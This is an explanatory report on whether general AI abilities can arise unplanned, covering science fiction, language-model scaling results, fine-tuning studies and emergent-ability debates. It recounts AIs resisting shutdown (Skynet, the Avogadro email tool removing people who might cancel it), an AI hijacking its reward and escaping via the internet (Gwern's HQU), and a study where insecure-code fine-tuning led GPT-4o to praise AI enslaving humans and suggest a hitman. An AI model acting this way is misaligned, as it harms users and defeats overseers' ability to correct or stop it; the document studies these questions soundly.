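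Sawyer at least recognises that a mind would need a chance to learn. In Clarke and Heinlein, a mind appears once a machine has enough parts. Having enough parts isn't sufficient, since an untrained language model has as many parameters as a trained one and is useless. The switches in a telephone exchange connect calls, and no process adjusts them to do anything else. A network of AI agents is a more serious possibility than a network of switches, because each agent can already reason.

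### Programs that outgrow their jobs

Other writers start from a program with a limited task. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student writes a program to break into mainframe computers, with instructions to acquire memory and avoid detection. He thinks he has lost the program, but it spreads from computer to computer over telephone lines, becomes intelligent over several years, and contacts him.

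In Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), a machine mind grows out of a cancelled government project. The US National Security Agency designs a security program to run on computer networks and gradually become more capable. The agency abandons the work but accidentally leaves one copy running. Years later, hackers encounter a figure called the Mailman, who replies to messages only after long delays. The Mailman turns out to be the program, which is too slow to imitate a person in live conversation.

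The Master Control Program in the film *Tron* (1982) began as a chess program. By the start of the film it runs a company's computers, blackmails the executive in charge and plans to break into the Pentagon. It gained its broad abilities mostly by absorbing other programs rather than by getting better at chess, so it is an imperfect example of spontaneous emergence.

William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (2011) is the most believable of this group. An email company develops a tool that rewrites messages so that the recipient is more likely to agree. The tool uses so many servers that the company may cancel it, so its designer secretly instructs it to promote its own project and gives it access to the company's email. It then alters and sends messages to obtain more servers, hire contractors and remove people who might shut it down. The tool does this because it is good at writing persuasive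 emails and its project cannot succeed if someone cancels it, so the plot doesn't require it to become conscious or hostile.

In three of these four stories, a person gives the program its drive to expand. Ryan's student tells it to collect memory, the agency in *True Names* wants a program that grows, and Hertling's designer writes the instruction that leads to the expansion. These stories therefore support spontaneous emergence less than they first appear to, and better illustrate how a developer can give a limited program an open-ended goal and stop paying attention.

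Skynet, from the *Terminator* films, had much more ambitious makers. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the US military gives an AI system control of its strategic weapons. The system learns very quickly and becomes self-aware within a month. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it starts a nuclear war. The developers meant to build a powerful, autonomous system, but it became more capable than they intended. Self-awareness matters less to the plot than it seems to. Any system that controlled weapons and pursued a goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards.

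### A training run that goes too far

In his short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), Gwern Branwen tries to reach a similar outcome using only known machine learning methods. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook needs extra results to satisfy a reviewer, so he starts a routine experiment and goes out to the bars. The system, HQU, evolves learning programs out of basic mathematical operations and tests them on a huge variety of tasks, including games, programming and using websites. The run stays below 50,000 petaflop-days of computing, the threshold at which an international agreement would require a month's notice and approval from an ethics board. Regulators had chosen that limit because an earlier disaster apparently needed more than 75,000.

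During the night, one small design choice turns out slightly better than usual, and the advantage compounds. At 3 a.m., HQU suddenly finds a new way to solve a whole class of tasks. Nobody is watching, and the charts would not have helped much, because they average so many tasks that the change appears as a small bump. HQU now has a concept of itself as an agent in a world, and it works out that its reward comes from software on a computer much like its own.

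HQU then reads an old web page about Clippy, an imaginary AI that turns on its makers. The description fits HQU's situation, so it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. This shifts its choices slightly towards what Clippy would do. HQU treats those choices as further evidence, and the probability rises to 0.1%. It also calculates that taking control of its own reward would yield far more than doing its tasks. It escapes through the live internet connection that its training required, and the rest of the story is about conquest.

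Several of the early steps come from real research. AutoML-Zero, a Google project, evolved simple learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. DeepMind's MuZero learned to plan in games without being given the rules. In "grokking", a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly starts to solve new ones. Researchers first reported this in small networks learning simple arithmetic, but suddenly grasping arithmetic is far from forming a concept of oneself. Branwen attributes that step partly to luck, and admits in the story that such a small model would rarely have made the discovery.

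Some readers looked for impossible steps in the story. One objection was that if a general system could find new ways to break into computers, specialised systems would have found them first, and the vulnerable computers would already have been repaired or taken over by someone else. Defenders replied that general language models had beaten specialised ones at several language tasks, and that people who find security flaws often sell them secretly. They conceded that it was odd for one engineer's experiment to have no serious rivals. Readers also disputed whether a machine could find and alter its own reward. Whales and people have a sense of self and still can't rewire their motives, but software is much easier to change than neurons.

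These arguments were mostly about the takeover. Even a severe critic found it plausible that a model could develop something like a self in the right circumstances. The machine mind's emergence is also less accidental than it looks, because MoogleBook's researchers chose the tasks to produce broad abilities, and the company wanted agents because they are more useful than tools. They got the kind of system they were aiming for, but it went much further than they intended and emerged when they hadn't planned for it.

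### What studies of the genre found

Few researchers have studied these stories systematically. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction writers to select 115 fictional AIs, nearly all from Japan or the United States. They scored each AI from 0 to 1 on qualities such as generality, consciousness and resemblance to a human body, then used a statistical method to group similar ones, which produced four types.

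| Type | Number | Average generality | Average consciousness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.41 | 0.85 | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.34 | 0.84 | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.79 | 0.81 | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.04 | 0.08 | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

In this sample, AIs with almost no general ability also have almost no consciousness, and the most general type is nearly always conscious. Science fiction readers could easily conclude that generality and consciousness go together. Osawa and colleagues also found that AIs made up of many cooperating units seemed less human, and they suggest that people find it hard to imagine an intelligence composed of many simpler ones. If so, the public may find it harder to picture a mind emerging from such a collective than to picture a resentful robot.

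The infrastructure type does not appear in the sample before 1970. Leinster's logics, Clarke's telephones and Heinlein's Mike are all earlier, so this date probably reflects which AIs the experts selected or how they scored them. The study also did not record whether anyone intended to create each AI, so it can't show how common unplanned minds are.

The designer Chris Noessel came closer to that question in *Untold AI* (2018), a series of articles comparing what screen stories teach about AI with what researchers recommend. Noessel listed nearly 120 films and television shows and identified 35 lessons an audience might draw from them. He then collected recommendations from AI manifestos and looked for matches with the lessons.

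The lesson that AI will spontaneously develop sentience or emotions was the tenth most common, appearing in twelve films. These include *Short Circuit*, where lightning strikes a military robot, and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. According to Noessel, films with this lesson averaged just over 40% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, one of the lowest averages for any of the 35 lessons. The lesson matched none of the researchers' recommendations. Noessel calls it "a stupid trope" and mocks the idea that champagne on a keyboard could make a computer care about someone's love life.

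Noessel chose the labels alone, and admits the process was more craft than science. The first two *Terminator* films are missing from the twelve, although a character in the second gives the exact minute at which Skynet becomes self-aware. Noessel dismissed such plots partly because he thought AI would mostly be what people program it to be, which was true of Deep Blue but is not true of language models. Champagne is still an absurd cause, but a model's abilities can now plausibly surprise the people who trained it.

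The survey also found 27 recommendations that no film or show had illustrated and 22 that at least one had. One missing subject was how to measure AI systems' abilities so that people can tell when the systems are becoming dangerous. Noessel thinks design and development are hard to make exciting on screen because they are slow and repetitive. This may also explain why accidents are popular, since a lightning strike takes a few seconds and a realistic account of training would take up most of the film.

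### Drama and prediction

Many people who study science fiction would say that it shouldn't be judged as prediction. An article from the Computer History Museum praises Leinster's foresight but argues that few writers were trying to predict the future, and that most were telling stories about universal themes, such as our dependence on tools and the fear of losing control of them. Osawa and colleagues likewise warn that science fiction exists mainly to entertain and that its plots may neglect real social conditions. They read many human-like AIs as metaphors for people, and connect the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* with racial discrimination and slave labour.

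Seen this way, the unplanned mind is a dramatic device. It surprises the characters and the audience at the same time, needs no villain, and saves the author from explaining how anyone built it. A good plot about an unplanned mind is therefore no evidence that one could arise. The stories can still affect what people look for, and they mislead in two ways.

The first is the moment of awakening. In Clarke, Heinlein and *Terminator 2*, the machine becomes important when it becomes conscious. But a system can outperform people without being conscious, and because generality increases by degrees, there may be no distinct moment to notice. Someone waiting for signs of an awakening would overlook Hertling's email tool, which has none. Branwen mocks this way of thinking in a long aside where he insists that the machine only "fake-plans" and "fake-thinks", then adds that the deaths are real.

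The other is motive. Noessel complains that machines in films often go wrong for no reason or a silly one, such as revenge. Training isn't particularly likely to make a chess program or a protein predictor resentful. Language models are more complicated, because they learn from human writing and can imitate the motives in it, including those of fictional machines. That is how HQU comes to behave like Clippy. For a system without such influences, Joe is a better guide than Skynet, because all the trouble Joe causes comes from doing its job too well.

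### Vinge's four routes

Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a novelist, did more than anyone to bring the idea of a network waking up from fiction into forecasting. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Researchers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". People might become superhuman through very close connections with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

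The second route resembles Clarke's story, except that Vinge counted the users as part of the network. A network of people and computers already contains a great deal of intelligence, so less would have to arise by accident than in a telephone system. Vinge grouped this route with closer human-computer connections as "intelligence amplification", and thought it probably easier than building an AI from scratch. He also observed that most people developing such technology didn't recognise it as intelligence amplification. Someone who designs a better way to share information may see it only as a convenience, even if it makes the network more capable.

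Vinge thought surprise was likely on the first route too. He expected the software for a human-level machine to require many false starts, so hardware would be well ahead of the human brain by the time anyone succeeded. A small improvement in software could then have a very large effect. He imagined the researchers protesting that they had been "just tweaking some parameters" and that their earlier models had been "catatonic". Something close to this happens at MoogleBook. Like Butler, Vinge saw competition as the driving force, and he doubted that even frightened governments could stop it.

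Vinge based his confidence largely on the steady improvement of hardware and did not explain how a network would wake up. He allowed that the whole thing might never happen, perhaps because brains are far more powerful than most people supposed. But he also said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. No novelist had needed to give such dates, and they let people eventually check whether he was right.

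## Can training on one narrow task produce general ability?

Machine learning has a process that can teach a machine something new, which most stories about unplanned machine minds leave out. Pre-training teaches a language model only to predict the next word, yet the model can then add, translate and write programs. AlphaZero was also trained for a single task, winning a board game, but it can do nothing else. Comparing the two can help show when narrow training leads to general ability.

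### Why predicting words rewards other skills

In pre-training, a language model is scored only on how well it predicts the next word, but the text covers almost everything people write about. Predicting all of it well therefore takes many of the skills the writers used.

When predicting the last number in "Three tickets at £14 each came to £42", a model that has learned only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over a hundred numbers, giving 42 a probability of 0.01. Its score would be 4.6, where lower is better. A model that can multiply might give 42 a probability of 0.9, for a score of about 0.1.

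Predicting other words requires translation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) gives an example from the training data of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019. A man on a web page says that he hates the word "perfume" and that it sounds better in French: "parfum". A model that knows some French is much more likely to predict "parfum".

Predicting the next word in a story sometimes requires understanding a character's motives. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has forged their father's will. She invites him to dinner and tells him that the lawyers found nothing wrong. If the next sentence begins "She wanted him to feel", a likely next word is "safe", but a reader can only guess this by working out what she is planning.

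A model can learn tasks from sentences that nobody has labelled as exercises. Radford and colleagues explain why in terms of probability. Learning a single task means learning p(output | input), the probability of each possible output for a given input. A system that performs many tasks must also account for which task it faces, so it needs p(output | input, task). Ordinary text can contain the task, the input and the output. For example, one string of words might contain "translate to French", an English sentence and its French translation. A model that predicted every word of such strings as well as possible would also translate as well as possible, because the translation is part of the string.

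This argument explains broad ability better than it explains superhuman performance. A model that imitates writers perfectly will also imitate their mistakes. However, some text, such as a table of experimental results, is harder to predict than it was to write.

The argument also shows only that training rewards these skills, not that a model will acquire them. A model can improve its score by memorising common phrases instead, and a rarely needed skill has little effect on the average. If one word in 100,000 depended on multiplication, learning to multiply would improve the average score by less than 0.00005. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large models could learn several tasks through prediction alone, but much more slowly than with direct training. It took a larger experiment to find out whether ordinary web pages would be enough.

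### GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues tested it on various tasks without further training. To get a summary, for instance, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue.

GPT-2's results were uneven. Its answers to questions about a passage scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, while people score about 89. This matched or beat three of four earlier systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions.

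GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised its developers, who had removed non-English pages from its training data. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when translating from French to English. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5, so GPT-2 was a poor translator. But Radford and colleagues found only about 10 megabytes of French in its training data, or 0.025% of the text.

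OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could learn a task from examples in the prompt, the text a user gives to a model. They typically supplied 10 to 100 examples, followed by a new case to solve. The parameters did not change, so the model retained nothing from the examples once it had finished.

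With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved every two-digit addition problem, 80.2% of three-digit ones and about 25% of four-digit ones. A smaller version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half of the two-digit problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so memorization cannot explain most of the correct answers. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating.

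Brown and colleagues also invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear on web pages. In one type, the model had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". GPT-3 solved about 4% of puzzles of this type from an instruction alone and 38% after seeing examples, which suggests that it learned the task from the prompt. It could not spell words backwards even with examples.

OpenAI did not set out to teach GPT-2 and GPT-3 addition or French, and in that sense they performed tasks they were never trained for, as is often said. But their training text contained many sums and some translations, and Brown and colleagues leave open how often GPT-3 learned a new task from its prompt rather than recognising one from pre-training.

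### AlphaZero and a single board

AlphaZero learned by self-play, starting with the rules of the game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these figures to explore the most promising continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaZero plays both sides this way until the game ends.

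Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search program's choices, and its estimates closer to the final results. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Because AlphaZero plays against itself, it always has an opponent at its own level.

This process can produce superhuman play, but it doesn't reward any other skill. Every training game uses the same board and the same rules. An adjustment that taught the network some French would not help it win, and the games contain no French to learn from. DeepMind had to train separate networks for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Further games would not improve a network that already played chess perfectly.

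*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) makes the same point about self-play in general. An agent that plays Go against itself will not learn to drive, write poetry or do science, however long it plays, because the environment never changes. Whether AlphaZero could come to pursue wider goals is a different question from whether it could acquire wider skills.

AlphaZero and GPT-2 were each trained to improve a narrow score. The main difference was the range of situations in which they were scored. Text describes much of human life, so broad knowledge helps a model predict it, while only knowledge of Go helps a model play Go.

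Othello-GPT comes close to a controlled test of this explanation because it applied a language model's training method to data from a board game. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of Othello moves, each written only as a label such as "A4". They did not give the model the rules or tell it there was a board, but it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

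The researchers then looked for the board inside the model using probes, which are small programs that learn to read information from a larger model's internal numbers. The probes could recover which squares held which discs. When the researchers altered the internal numbers to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to fit that board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

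Predicting a sequence can therefore lead a model to represent whatever produced the sequence. But Othello-GPT learned only Othello, and it did not learn to win. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them did not require telling good moves from bad ones. Othello-GPT was much smaller than GPT-2, but a larger version would also have seen only Othello moves. For general ability, the breadth of the training data seems to matter much more than the training method.

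### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that an agent that already succeeds at many tasks must have learned a world model, by which they mean the ability to predict what each action will lead to. This goes beyond Othello-GPT's representation of the current board.

Their proof applies to environments with a limited number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as fetching a tool, opening a machine and replacing a part. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If it can do this for all goals of up to *n* steps, anyone who observes its choices can work out an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action leads from one state to another. The error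 in the estimate is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose that P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The estimate is within 0.24 of the truth for an agent that can handle 11 steps, and within 0.075 for one that can handle 101. An agent that can handle longer plans must have a more accurate world model.

In the proof, an agent chooses between two goals. For example, a robot facing a door that sometimes sticks could aim for the door to open at most three times in ten attempts, or more than three times. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. An observer can change the number three, note where the robot switches goals, and use that to estimate how often the door opens. The robot's behaviour therefore contains that information, whatever its internal design. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need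 a world model.

This result suggests one way for unplanned abilities to arise. The proof shows that an agent must learn how its environment works to succeed at even a fairly small set of simple goals. In principle, it could use the same knowledge to pursue any other goal in that environment. A developer could train a robot on a short list of jobs and find that it knows enough to do many more.

But the world model covers only the environment where the agent succeeds. A robot that can carry out long plans in a factory must know how the factory works, but it doesn't need to know anything about the city outside. Richens and colleagues also note that their theorem proves the agent has this information, not that it uses it to plan. They conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. General ability is therefore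 unlikely to come easily from training in a narrow environment.

### Narrow training on a general model

Developers today often start with a model that has already learned from a huge range of text, rather than with random parameters, and train it further on something more specific. This is called fine-tuning. Narrow training can have much broader effects on such a model than on AlphaZero.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and another to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. The table gives scores out of 100.

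| Test | Before fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

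Both versions became much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved programming and science, and did not harm the other skills in the table. Imitation improved science and planning but made the model much worse at several other skills. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models. For most of the models that were good at mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other subjects, but they carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning.

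The researchers think this happens because reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely, while imitation trains it to write like another model. Reinforcement learning most changed the probabilities of logical connectives such as "but" and "so", which are useful in any kind of reasoning.

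These results give some support to Epoch AI's "deep" picture, in which improving one ability improves others. They don't show that training on mathematics alone can produce general ability, because Qwen3-14B's pre-training had already covered science and programming. Some of the gains may also be superficial. Both methods raised the planning score from about 11 to over 65, perhaps partly because the original model had not learned how to set out an answer.

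Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves across many subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained security flaws, with no comment or warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

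Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause it, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. They suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to slip flaws into people's programs without telling them may be learning to act like someone who means harm, which could explain why it also gives malicious advice about marriage.

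The fine-tuning in this experiment spread a tendency to use knowledge harmfully beyond the training task, but it did not give GPT-4o any new general ability, although the experiment is sometimes cited as an example of narrow training with general results. The model already knew what a hitman was, for example. The finding matters to anyone who fine-tunes a general model for one job and assumes it is now specialised, because the model usually keeps its other abilities but may use them differently.

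### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The company said it had not explicitly trained the model to have these abilities, and described them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

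A news report, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic's own wording is narrower and easier to believe, because programmers spend much of their time finding and fixing bugs, and any large collection of code includes many security fixes.

Several sources agree that the abilities were real. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call them a step-change from earlier models in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic publication. The company was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found an improvement over previous models. Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to. Two years earlier, the best models could barely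 complete beginners' exercises.

Outsiders can't check what was in the training data, so the evidence that the skill was a by-product is mostly Anthropic's word. Two other facts fit the company's account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports much higher scores on many kinds of test, as one would expect if the cause was a general improvement. Epoch AI's review of the evidence also notes that sceptics have criticised Anthropic's claims about the model by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security tests. That result suggests other companies can reach similar results by improving their models generally.

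If Anthropic is right, a developer can get a powerful ability without aiming for it. But the ability in this case was closely related to skills Anthropic did aim for, and the company was already trying to build a very capable general model. This is a mild form of overshoot, and very different from a narrow system becoming general.

### Natural selection as a precedent

Natural selection is the oldest example of a narrow criterion producing general ability. It has no aims and favours whatever traits lead organisms to leave more descendants. Yet it produced humans, who can prove theorems and write operas, although neither activity helped their distant ancestors reproduce. Clune argues that evolution is the only method we know can produce general intelligence, because it has already done so.

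The evolutionary precedent resembles next-word prediction more than self-play. Reproduction is a single measure of success, but organisms have had to achieve it in a huge variety of circumstances. They also keep creating new circumstances for each other, in a way that a Go board never does for its players. Clune explains, for example, that gazelles create an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them.

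Biologists have proposed several special causes for advanced mental abilities, including unpredictable food supplies and complicated social lives. Richens and colleagues suggest that a simpler cause might have been enough. An animal that had to reach a series of goals without practising first, perhaps because failure meant death, would have needed a good model of its surroundings, which it could then have used for many other tasks. This is a possible explanation rather than a finding about any actual species.

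The comparison between evolution and AI has serious weaknesses. Evolution took billions of years and ran on an entire planet, an amount of trial and error that forecasters have tried to convert into computing power. Its environment was also far richer than any that programmers have built. Even then, general intelligence was a rare result. Bacteria have been under selection for much longer than animals have existed, yet they have not evolved it. People could only ask this question on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so its evolution here is weak evidence about how likely it was.

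Evolution also had no overseer who could notice that apes were becoming unusually clever and stop the process. AI developers can test a system during training and switch it off, so general ability is less likely to emerge unnoticed, but only if they test for abilities they don't expect. Developers can also make the process much faster than evolution by choosing the environment and using known learning methods.

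Clune proposes to imitate evolution deliberately with what he calls AI-generating algorithms. These would automatically search for better network designs, better learning methods and better environments to learn in. He thinks the environments are the hardest part and the least studied. He proposes an algorithm that keeps inventing new challenges, and hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge as the solution to some of them. Simply rewarding intelligence wouldn't work, he argues, just as one couldn't breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because they would all score zero.

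He and his colleagues tried a small version of this with a program called POET, in which simulated robots learn to cross obstacle courses. When a robot does well enough on a course, POET makes a slightly different copy of the course. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the existing robots, then trains a copy of the best robot on it. Robots that had learned useful skills on one course sometimes replaced robots that were stuck on another. But POET could only vary things like the height of the obstacles and the width of the gaps, so its robots never learned to open doors or solve mathematics problems.

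Clune thinks a more powerful version could succeed suddenly, and that the scientist responsible might not know until afterwards. He admits that this makes the old story of a researcher who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes up to a new mind more plausible for his approach than for others. The result would be only partly unintended, since the researcher would have been trying to create general AI but would be surprised by when it arrived and what it was like.

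He contrasted this with training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text. He thought none of these would suddenly make it sentient, however much computing power it used. But sentience is different from general ability, and generating text should not be grouped with playing Go when the question is about general ability.

### Was the breadth a choice?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the generality of language models was an accident. If broad data produces general skills, then the people who chose broad data were also choosing general skills.

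GPT-2's history supports the sceptic. Radford and colleagues criticise existing systems as "narrow experts" and say they want more general ones. They sought as large and varied a collection of text as possible so that it would include demonstrations of many different tasks. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the model, also says that the company built the dataset for diversity. The researchers built GPT-2 to test their theory that a model would learn many tasks, and so become more general, by predicting varied text.

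The sceptic's reply is much weaker for particular abilities. The same researchers tried to exclude French from the training data, but their model could still translate it a little. Anthropic wanted a model that was better at programming and got one that was also skilled at attacking computer systems. In both cases, the developers chose to build a broad model without knowing every ability it would have.

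Developers can also want a general model for a narrow purpose. A company that needs a program to answer customers' questions may start from a general model because it interprets their questions better than a specialised one. The product does not need the model's other abilities, but it would be hard to call them an accident, since anyone can find out that the model is general before buying it.

A real accident would require developers to mistake broad data for narrow data. Hospital records, for example, despite their specialised subject, include doctors' notes with arithmetic, bits of other languages and guesses about why patients stopped taking their medicine. Training a model to predict these notes would reward some of the same skills as predicting the web. A single hospital's records are probably too few and too repetitive to produce a general system. A developer with a much larger collection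 would have less reason to be confident that the system would stay narrow, because the label "hospital records" is a poor guide to what a model can learn from them.

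## Do new abilities arrive without warning, and would developers notice?

Developers can still respond to a model that learns more than they expected if the extra abilities appear gradually or if someone tests for them in time. In 2022, researchers, most of them at Google, collected cases where an ability seemed to appear all at once as models grew. Researchers still disagree about how many of these jumps are real and whether anyone could have predicted them.

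### Jumps on single tasks

Many writers call an ability "emergent" if developers did not specifically train for it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper gathers published results for five families of language models and plots each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it.

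On eight tasks, smaller models did about as well as random guessing, but scores rose sharply once models were large enough. One test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

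Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also describe a case where developers misjudged why a model had failed. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later passed the test without such a redesign, because it was much larger.

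### The argument that scoring creates the jumps

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that models improve smoothly, but all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

Their argument starts from the well-established finding that a model's average prediction score falls smoothly as the model grows. The score for one token (a word or fragment of a word) is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of getting that token right. For illustration, they suppose that the average score equals (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants, with α below zero. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly with N. But an exact-answer test gives credit only if every token is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer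 is the single-token probability raised to the power L.

The table shows the effect for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone looking only at the last column might think the weakest model had no ability at all. On a test of only 100 questions, that model would score exactly zero about nine times out of ten, even though it gets half the tokens right.

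Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jump became a steady improvement when they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of requiring an exact match. With exact-match scoring but many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the claimed jumps. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. They also produced jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly.

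Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already giving the right answer a higher probability while their test scores stayed flat. They argued that long answers could not be the whole explanation, since jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks. But multiple-choice scoring has a threshold too. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.28 to 0.32 while the most likely wrong option stays at 0.30, the score for that question goes from zero to one.

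The criticism is convincing for the arithmetic tasks, which were among the best-known examples. It doesn't show that every jump is an illusion, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming this.

### Why whole answers still matter

Better scoring would not remove the practical problem. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. An attack on a computer network either gets in or fails, and a bridge design with one wrong number may be useless.

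The same arithmetic has a stronger effect on longer tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent can't correct its mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task less than 1% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. Real agents can often notice and repair errors, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a smooth improvement in accuracy per step can quickly turn an unreliable system into one that usually finishes the task.

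The 2023 argument is useful mainly because it shows how to get a warning. A developer can measure the accuracy of each step, or the probability that a model gives to the right answer, and watch it rise before the model can finish the task. This only works if the developer has thought to test for the ability and has correct answers to compare with.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by training loss (the −ln *p* score averaged over all the training text) instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them twelve tests.

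On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were English and Chinese exams and school mathematics problems in both languages, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 0.11. Models with the same loss did equally well, whatever their size.

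Du and colleagues checked the two exams with smoother measures. The probability the model gave to the correct choice also stayed flat until the threshold and then rose. The Brier score, based on the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved somewhat earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this does not necessarily mean the model was getting better at the task.

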